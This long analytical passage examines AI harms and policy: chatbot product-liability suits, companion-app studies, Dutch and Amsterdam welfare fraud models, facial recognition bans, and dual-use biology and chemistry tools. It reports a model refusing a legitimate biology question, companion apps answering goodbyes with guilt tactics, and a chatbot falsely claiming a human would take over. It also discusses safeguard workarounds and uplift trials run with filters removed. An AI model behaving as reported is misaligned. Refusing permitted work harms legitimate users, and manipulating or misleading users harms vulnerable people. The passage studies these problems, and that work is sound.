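American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the *risk-benefit* test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, which depends largely on whether a safer reasonable design existed.

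California has accepted either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). If a plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, but Florida's Supreme Court declined to impose that requirement in 2015.

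The consumer expectations test works well for a ladder, but it is harder to say how safe an ordinary person in 2024 expected a chatbot to be. The argument about whether a safer design was available will therefore probably matter more. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, lists the alternatives that plaintiffs propose in the GPT-4o cases, including ending conversations about self-harm and referring users to crisis help more forcefully. It isn't hard to imagine a safer alternative to what the plaintiffs allege in the case of Zane Shamblin, another user who died. They say ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there.

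National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) questions whether the tests fit language models, because engineers usually can't trace a chatbot's reply to a line of code as they can trace a brake failure to a part. This problem seems less serious than it first looks, since age checks, memory settings and crisis referrals are ordinary product decisions, and a tester can compare two versions of a model for sycophancy by giving both the same conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. That doesn't prove that a better version was feasible when Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, which his parents would need to show.

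It is harder to decide what "safer" means. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever a user mentions suicide avoids giving bad answers, but it also cuts that person off at a dangerous moment. The jury has to weigh such side effects with little research to guide it.

Another of OpenAI's defences is that ChatGPT is a "software based service" rather than a product. The Raines' amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* also includes negligence claims, which can apply to services, so National Law Review goes too far in saying that this defence could decide the litigation if a court accepts it.

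Free-speech advocates object to this line of cases. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's treatment of the constitutional question cursory and notes that courts have blocked similar claims against other media for decades, including a mother's claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The objection has little force against age checks, which don't censor any idea, but much more against a court order to make a chatbot less agreeable, because that would change the content of its replies. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he also thinks early wins like Garcia's may come to nothing.

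### What the studies can show about cause

A lawsuit about one death can't establish how often chatbots do harm. More than 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, and ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so thousands of those who die will have used it recently even if it has no effect on suicide. The chat logs in cases like Raine's are evidence that the connection is more than coincidence, but lawyers selected those cases, so they may not be typical.

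The best-known experiment is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choosing. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

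The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so this result may simply reflect lonely people talking more. The randomised features had small and mixed effects. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one makes people lonelier than having none. It also included no children.

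In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness in the short term about as much as talking to a person did. Their 2025 paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps responded when users said goodbye. The apps answered more than a third of farewells with guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or similar tactics. The researchers then randomly assigned adults to receive either manipulative or neutral replies to their goodbyes. The manipulative replies increased further engagement by up to 14 times, and people stayed more out of curiosity or annoyance than enjoyment.

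This is good evidence that a design choice can keep people talking, though it doesn't show that the extra time hurts them. One of the six apps, a wellness product called Flourish, used none of the tactics, so a company can evidently sell a companion without those tactics.

### Age limits, parental controls and SB 243

In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. An age limit changes who can use a model, so strictly speaking it is a capability limit, though a narrow one. OpenAI instead kept its teenage users and added parental controls in September 2025. These let a parent link accounts, set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI later began estimating users' ages from how they use the product.

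California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies specifically to companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. Operators must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

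There is little evidence that these measures work. OpenAI's 91% is a score on the company's own test, which measures replies rather than what happened to users. Reminders may do little for someone already attached. Character.AI was displaying a notice that its Characters' words were fiction while Sewell was using it. Parental controls only help if parents use them. In 2024 Snapchat's chief executive told the Senate that about 200,000 parents used its controls, when the app had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. The alerts might still help the few families who turn them on. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, which should give researchers some data.

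### Vulnerable users and profitable conversations

OpenAI's point that Adam Raine was already at risk is a serious argument about what caused his death, but a weaker one about design, because it is predictable that some users will be troubled. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The British gas suicides also involved vulnerable people, and making the gas less toxic seems to have saved many lives. More human contact may well be the real remedy for loneliness, but companies can remove manipulative responses to users' goodbyes right away.

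Value sensitive design only works if designers have permission to act on what they find, and a company may not want to give it. A companion app that tells users to log off and phone a friend may lose them to one that doesn't. Subscriptions reduce this pressure a little, since every extra message costs the company money, but advertising rewards more use, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. This commercial pressure is the main reason to think that voluntary design won't be enough, and that liability or laws like SB 243 have to make careless design more expensive. Designers can also have trouble getting heard outside the market, for example in a public agency that wants to catch welfare fraud.

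It is also unclear whose values the designers should build in. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested at losing a model they had grown fond of that the company restored it for paying customers almost immediately. Those users wanted the warmth that the Raines blame. Alan Borning, one of the founders of value sensitive design, and Michael Muller argued in 2012 that its proponents should stop claiming that certain values are universal and be more open about whose views the method reflects. A later guide, Friedman (2017), includes steps for stating the designers' own position and identifying conflicts between values, but somebody still has to resolve those conflicts. The case for strict settings that the user can't turn off is strong for a 14-year-old, and weaker for an adult who knows that her companion is software and enjoys its company.

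### Why a limit on dangerous skills would miss this

Filtering training data or withholding a model can help when the harm depends on rare knowledge. Removing information about suicide methods might have helped in some of the ChatGPT cases, but it would not have prevented the conversations that the district court quotes in the Garcia case, which consist mostly of endearments, jealousy and talk of coming home. A model learns to write these from ordinary dialogue and fiction. It needs the same ability to comfort someone, and removing that ability would leave little of a conversational model.

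Limiting access to the whole technology would have prevented the harm, and Garcia's complaint describes an attempt to limit access. In 2021 two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release the conversational model LaMDA to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left and founded Character Technologies.

Design changes have an advantage here that they lack against phishing, because most lonely people use an app more or less as it comes, while a criminal who dislikes a product's safeguards will look for another model. Some users do get around the safeguards, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did, and a determined user can run an open-weight companion that has none. But a change to ChatGPT's default settings reaches hundreds of millions of people who will never look for a way around it.

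## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands: harm from institutions

A chatbot deals with its user directly, but when a government uses software to look for welfare fraud, people are harmed through laws and officials. This makes it easier to argue that the software was never the main problem. The best-known case is the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands.

### How small mistakes became large debts

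The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, up to 96% for low-income families and about a third for high-income ones. The tax office pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, which makes the scheme easy to cheat. One criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pressing for tougher checks since 2011, and the "Bulgarian fraud" made them press harder.

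Honest parents suffered because the tax office could reclaim their whole childcare benefit and stop future payments over a missing signature on the nursery contract, or a late or incomplete payment of their own share, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Suppose a nursery place costs €10,000 a year, and a poor family receives €9,600 in benefit and has to pay the other €400. If the family pays only €300, the tax office could demand all €9,600 back. A rich family that fell €100 short would have to repay its smaller benefit of about €3,300.

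The tax office also made these debts hard to pay off. When parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it automatically assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" and refused to let them pay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some parents lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke up. Amnesty International adds that the tax office had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not the accusation was right.

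The affair became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. But Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the next election, and he stayed in office. The government promised each victim at least €30,000.

The number of victims is still in dispute. The state has compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to sources in an investigation by the newspaper NRC. If they are right, there were at most about 24,000 victims. The government had accepted parents as victims if they said the tax office had stopped their benefit without a warning letter. Records showed that many had received letters, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate. By NRC's account, the responsible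 ministers had blocked the use of these records, partly because they feared seeming to distrust parents again. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings and said it could not give a number without reassessing every file.

### What the risk model did

From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax office used a risk classification model to decide which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how the model worked. The office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with those examples on a few dozen indicators and gave it a score between 0 and 1. The indicators, listed in the government's *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel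 voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, included the distance from home to nursery, the number of house moves and the number of outstanding debts. The applications with the highest scores went to officials, who made the decision but could not see why the model had picked those applications.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not having Dutch citizenship raised the score, though the agency's director said it could never produce a high score by itself. The model did not use an applicant's specific foreign nationality or a Dutch citizen's second nationality. The tax office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The data protection authority judged its use unlawful and discriminatory. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reports a fine of €2.75 million for the tax office's handling of nationality.

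Low income also raised the score. The ministry confirmed this in answers to other news organisations, which the magazine LINDA. reported. Families the model selected had an average income of about €21,000, compared with about €70,000 for all families on childcare benefit. Only 23% of the selected applicants had a partner, compared with 86% overall. Some of these gaps may reflect real errors, since a single mother with irregular shifts has more changes to report than a couple on fixed salaries.

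Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they used only a database search to find the 6,047 applicants with that nationality and investigated all of them.

### What the law and the tax office did

The model probably caused less of the scandal than its fame suggests. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency's own study, counts about 5,500 recognised victims among the roughly 80,000 people the model selected. Those victims are about one in eight of the people the state has compensated. Many of the others came under suspicion in other ways, for instance when investigators targeted a whole childcare organisation and everyone who used it.

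The study also compared 1,200 applications that the model had picked with 1,200 from other checks. It found no sign that officials treated the model's picks more harshly, but they were careless with both groups. When parents on childcare benefit failed to answer a request for documents, or answered only in part, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases picked by the model and in 14 of 197 others. In the rest, they cut or stopped the benefit without one. The agency was examining itself, though two outside professors checked the method. The study did not examine whether the model had picked the right people.

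The junior finance minister wrote to parliament that officials lowered or stopped the benefit in more than two thirds of the cases the model selected (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2023). Those cases must include many honest people, because the rules took the benefit away over an unanswered letter or a missing signature, so the rate makes the model look more accurate than it was. If the tax office then used the decisions as new training examples, the model would have become better at finding such honest people.

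The courts could have stopped this earlier. For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that the law required parents to repay everything, and it reversed this position only in October 2019. *Blind voor mens en recht*, the report of a later parliamentary inquiry (Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening), puts most of the blame on the state. In its main conclusions, the report criticises badly designed laws, the treatment of people who made small mistakes as fraudsters, and the long failure of every branch of the state to protect them.

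If the tax office had kept the model but reclaimed only the missing €100, most of the selected families would have received an annoying letter and a small bill. If it had kept the repayment rule but selected families at random, it would still have ruined people, though fewer of them would have been poor or foreign.

### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam began designing its own fraud model, Smart Check, in 2019. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, examined it with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from handing over people's records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes the MIT Technology Review story, and the statistics are in Lighthouse Reports'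 *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening, send fewer people to the investigators and be right more often.

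The city built Smart Check much as value sensitive design recommends, consulting the people affected and testing for harm along the way. The team chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up a contribution from each characteristic, so people can see what raised an applicant's score. The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The team trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

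The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to remove some characteristics, including age, from the algorithm, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop altogether. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on everybody was "disproportionate", but the city went ahead.

The city measured bias by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It ran the first version on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few agencies do. They wrongly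 flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's bias.

The team tried to correct the model by *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts in training. It gave more weight to applications that had deserved investigation if the applicant had a Western nationality, and less if the applicant did not. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between a foreign nationality and a faulty application. The gap nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

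In a summer 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the new version. The model flagged more people than caseworkers usually did and was hardly any better at finding the right ones. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because the team had set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. The team could easily have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though with only 1,600 applications some of it may be chance. The two accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully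 replaced them, which would rule out a direct comparison.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted another 12 months to improve it. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers without correcting the biases it had just measured in their work.

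### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam could have judged the same model differently if it had used a different measure of fairness. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, with fraud rates of 20% and 10%. A model finds half of the fraud in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group have committed fraud. It treats the groups alike by both of those measures, but it wrongly flags 12.5% of the innocent applicants in the first group and about 5.6% in the second.

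| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Guilty applicants flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Innocent applicants | 800 | 900 |
| Innocent applicants flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Share of innocent applicants flagged | 12.5% | 5.6% |

An innocent person in the first group is still more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the group's fraud rate, *r* the share of the fraud that the model finds, and *v* the share of its flags that are right. The share of innocent people flagged is then

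*r* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *r* and *v* are the same for both groups, the result depends only on *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for the first group and 0.11 for the second. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. When fraud rates differ, a useful model can equalise all three measures only if it never flags an innocent person.

If the city required the model to flag 5.6% of innocent people in both groups and still find half of the fraud, the model would wrongly flag 44 people in the first group instead of 100. Its flags would then be right 69% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second. An official would have good reason to take a flag more seriously in the first group, which is also a kind of unequal treatment.

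Amsterdam's first model shows the same conflict. Among applicants whose applications needed no investigation, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch, which looks like bias against non-Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch needed no investigation, which looks like bias against the Dutch.

Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in saying that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, and the arithmetic only rules out closing all of them. The arithmetic also takes the fraud rates as given, but those rates depend on where investigators look. A group that officials have suspected for decades will have a higher recorded fraud rate, even if its members are no less honest than other people.

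### Suspicion before software

People who blame inequality for the harm AI does would say this is the real problem, and that correcting the model leaves it in place. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, objects that technical fixes treat centuries of inequality as an engineering puzzle, and that technical teams usually choose between fairness measures without democratic input.

Much in Dutch history supports this view. In 1984 a neighbour who worked for the local welfare office secretly watched the home of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, and noted a male friend's visits. The office cut her benefits because he might be supporting her, and she had to go to court to get them back. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant at home.

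Rotterdam's fraud algorithm ranked people partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and it targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that anyone who had compared the algorithm's categories with the history of Dutch welfare could have predicted its biases before the city used it.

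If this is right, the remedy is mostly social, such as fairer repayment rules, higher benefits or less paperwork. Members of Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted the city to address the rising cost of living and the duty to report every change in one's circumstances. The city's spokesperson told the journalists that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". No choice of fairness measure could have changed that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such an algorithm would use much the same technology, and its mistakes would do people far less harm.

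The reply is that software spreads a bad decision further than people can. Grumböck's neighbour watched one woman, whereas the tax office's model picked out about 93,000 applications in under seven years. Other teams then used its scores to help choose whom to investigate for organised fraud. Nobody recorded the one-off requests for scores, so the ministry cannot reconstruct them all.

Software can also hide the reasons for a decision. Officials saw a high score but not the indicators behind it. In July 2017 the tax office told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select parents for checks. The agency's director did not concede until April 2019 that the tax office's answers had been wrong or incomplete. If the 2017 answer was an honest mistake, the tax office did not know how its own model worked.

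But software can also leave better evidence than people do. The authority could see the citizenship indicator in the model's scorecards, but it could not reconstruct most of the officials' regular searches by nationality, because an employee had deleted them. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias while building a model to replace them. Secrecy caused much of the harm in the childcare case, and a law can require a government to publish its models.

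Institutions seem to deserve most of the blame for the childcare scandal, but that doesn't justify keeping the software. Amnesty International blames harsh rules and racism, and still wants to ban self-learning algorithms in government decisions that have legal effects or seriously affect people. It also wants to ban using nationality or ethnicity to score people for risk of fraud or crime. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

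None of this harm required advanced AI. The tax office's model used a scorecard with a few dozen entries, Smart Check used 15 characteristics, and an ordinary computer can train models like these. A law that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold) would not have covered either. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more useful because it also regulates by use. It classifies AI that public authorities use to grant, cut or reclaim benefits as high-risk, however little computation went into it, but it would not have changed the repayment rule.

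### Banning facial recognition

Many people who stress inequality want to ban facial recognition outright, at least for the police. The software compares a face in a photo or video with a database of known faces. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, found that many of these programs falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In January 2020, after a false match, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed.

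The best programs have become much more accurate, but this doesn't satisfy the campaigners. Police watch poor and Black neighbourhoods more closely than others, and even a program that never made a mistake would help them do it. Reforming the police could take decades, while a city can ban a tool in one vote. Supporters of gun control reason similarly when they restrict guns without waiting for people to become less violent.

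San Francisco barred its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and more than a dozen US cities followed. The bans haven't completely stopped police from using it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches, and that Austin's police had received results from at least 13. Both counts are still probably far lower than they would be for a big-city force without a ban. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022, and the Post later found that its police had been getting live alerts from a private camera network, apparently outside the city's rules. City bans also don't bind federal agents, and since 2025 immigration officers have used a phone app to identify people by their faces. There is little research on whether the bans have prevented wrongful arrests.

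Detroit kept the technology but changed the rules for using it. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, its police may not arrest anyone based on a match alone. This addresses his case fairly directly, but not the wider objection to surveillance.

The European Parliament voted in 2023 to ban live facial recognition in public places altogether, but national governments insisted on exceptions for the police. Since February 2025, the AI Act has barred police from using it except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. Police can still use facial recognition to search recorded footage, under looser conditions.

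The Act also prohibits companies from building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The Dutch data protection authority had already fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for this under privacy law in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

In March 2025, weeks after the EU AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police took effect, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned Pride march. Critics called this a breach of the Act, but police can also identify marchers afterwards from recordings, which the ban does not cover.

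## Toxins and viruses: weighing dual-use research tools

Police can use the same face-matching software to find a missing child or to identify peaceful marchers. Some scientific tools can also be used for good or harm, and in chemistry and biology the worst uses could kill a great many people.

MegaSyn is a machine-learning model that proposes new molecules for use as medicines, and it normally avoids those it predicts to be toxic. In a 2021 experiment, two researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000. According to Anderljung and Hazell, the model predicted that some would be deadlier than VX, one of the most lethal nerve agents known. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, and they ran it on a 2015 laptop.

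The 40,000 molecules were only predicted to be poisonous. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer-aided drug design, points out that nobody made or tested any of them. Some may be harmless, and others may be impossible to produce. Anyone who wanted to make one would still need a workable method, the ingredients, a laboratory and the skill to do the work safely. The researchers published the result as a warning and left out the practical details.

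The experiment did show how easily someone can redirect such a tool. A model must be able to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them, and someone can use that same ability to seek them out.

### Dual use before AI

*Dual-use* means usable for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* takes its vocabulary from biology and defines the problem as research that "has the potential to be used for harm as well as for good". That definition fits most research, so American biosecurity policy uses a narrower category, *dual use research of concern*, for life sciences research that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health or security on a large scale.

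Worry about dual-use research grew out of a few experiments. In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse plagues reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus deadlier, even to vaccinated mice. Three years later, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that scientists review certain kinds of experiment for danger before starting them. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board first asked the teams and their journals to leave out the methods, then supported publication of revised papers in March 2012. The US government issued its first policy on such research the same month.

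The board's change of mind shows that these decisions are hard, because the details that might help an attacker could also help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Dual-use reasoning means weighing the harm that a piece of research makes easier against the good it does, then looking for a restriction narrower than a ban. For the ferret papers, the question was which paragraphs to print. An AI model that answers questions is harder to edit, because nobody can read every answer it might produce.

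### The misuse-use tradeoff as a formula

Anderljung and Hazell put this comparison into an equation, which multiplies two ratios:

*misuse-use tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio*

The value ratio describes the tool before anyone restricts it:

*value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)*

"Uses" here means legitimate uses, and harm and value include effects on other people. A value ratio above 1 means the tool does more harm than good.

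The targetedness ratio describes the restriction:

*targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)*

The effect on a misuse is the fraction of its harm that the restriction removes, and the effect on a use is the fraction of its value that the restriction destroys. (One sentence in the paper gives the targetedness ratio upside down. The equation is the version that works, because a better-aimed restriction should score higher.)

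Multiplied out, the expression is the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the value that it blocks. A result above 1 therefore favours the restriction, if it costs little to run.

Suppose a company hosts a model that designs drug molecules. It handles a million legitimate requests a year, worth $100 each. Once a year, somebody tries to use it to make a weapon, with a 1% chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A filter blocks 80% of such attempts and 1% of legitimate requests. It removes only half of the expected harm, because a blocked attacker may find another way. Researchers whose requests are blocked can apply for approval, so they lose only a quarter of each request's value.

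Now suppose a chatbot receives a million biology questions a year, of which 200,000 come from students cheating on homework. Each cheating question does $1 of harm, and each honest question is worth $2. The company blocks anything that resembles an assignment, which catches 60% of the cheating questions and 40% of the honest ones. Most of the blocked cheaters go to another chatbot, so the block prevents only 30% of the harm from the questions it catches. Honest users have no way to appeal and lose 60% of the value of their blocked questions.

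| | Weapons filter | Homework filter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses ÷ uses | 1 ÷ 1,000,000 | 200,000 ÷ 800,000 |
| Average harm ÷ average value | $1 billion ÷ $100 | $1 ÷ $2 |
| **Value ratio** | 10 | 0.125 |
| Share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught | 80% ÷ 1% | 60% ÷ 40% |
| Effect on a misuse ÷ effect on a use | 50% ÷ 25% | 30% ÷ 60% |
| **Targetedness ratio** | 160 | 0.75 |
| **Tradeoff** | 1,600 | 0.09 |
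| Harm prevented | $400 million | $36,000 |
| Value lost | $250,000 | $384,000 |

The weapons filter passes easily, but the homework filter fails because it destroys nearly $11 of value for every dollar of harm it prevents. The weapons filter's flags are still almost always wrong, since it stops 10,000 honest requests a year and at most one attacker. That error rate is acceptable because a wrongly flagged chemist only has to fill in a form, but it would be intolerable in a welfare office, where a wrong flag can take away someone's income.

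The method's weakness is that it relies on a guess about the attack's chance of success. If that chance were one in 100,000 instead of 1%, the weapons filter would score only 1.6, and at one in a million the filter would fail. Nobody knows the true chance to within a factor of a thousand. The formula still helps people see which numbers they disagree about.

Real filters against grave dangers can also block legitimate questions. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post by a biology researcher, describes a question about a laboratory method used to detect microbes in patients' samples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered it, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The molecular biologist who had written the question gave their best answers 85% and the older Claude Opus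 5 75%.

The scores come from one question and one judge, so they are weak evidence of which model is better. But the refusal left a legitimate user without an answer, and it would hardly have slowed an attacker, who could have asked the same open models.

### Three conditions for a limit

Models that design toxins are a good candidate for a limit under Anderljung and Hazell's three conditions, which are that later measures are weak, the possible harm is large and the restriction is well targeted. An attack with poison could happen almost anywhere, so it is hard to defend against, and punishing the attacker afterwards does not undo the deaths.

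If a tool does more harm than good, little is lost when a restriction makes it useless. A drug-design model probably does far more good than harm, but its worst misuse is so severe that it's still worth spending a lot of money on a carefully targeted restriction. One proposal is to keep the model on its owner's servers, block molecules above a certain level of predicted toxicity, and log requests. Researchers who work on antidotes could apply to see the blocked results.

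MegaSyn is an awkward example for this proposal. Two people built it with public materials, so a filter on one company's server would not stop another skilled chemist from building a copy. Anderljung and Hazell accept this and reply that reducing the number of people capable of an attack is still worthwhile. That is true, but the filter stops only people who can't build such a model themselves, and they would probably have had the most trouble making the poison too.

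Withholding specialised tools may also become less effective. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate biology models whose developers published only part of the method. The institute expects agents to get better at this, which would let people with little programming skill rebuild tools that developers have withheld.

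*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposes intervening earlier, by censoring the chemical data used to build such models. Anderljung and Hazell think later controls, outside AI, probably matter even more. They would have companies that make chemicals to order check what customers request.

### How much AI helps a beginner

In the formula, uplift determines how much harm a restriction prevents when it blocks an attacker's access to a model. If the model multiplies the attacker's chance of success by *u*, losing access returns that chance to its original level. The restriction therefore removes 1 − 1/*u* of the expected harm. The 50% in the weapons example corresponds to a model that doubles the chance of success. If *u* is 1, the restriction prevents no harm, no matter how destructive the weapon is.

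Early trials found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift done since 2023. In a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, those with a language model and the web did not do significantly better than those with only the web. An Anthropic trial with 30 experts that year also found no significant difference. But later tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 measured an uplift of 2.53 times. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

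Two larger trials published in February 2026 had very different results. In one, participants worked only at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific and programming experience, and each worked either only with the models or only without them. Everyone could search the web.

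Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. That comparison probably favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

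Answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one. Their only training was in safety and how to use a language model. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial tested what the models could do, not how well their safeguards worked.

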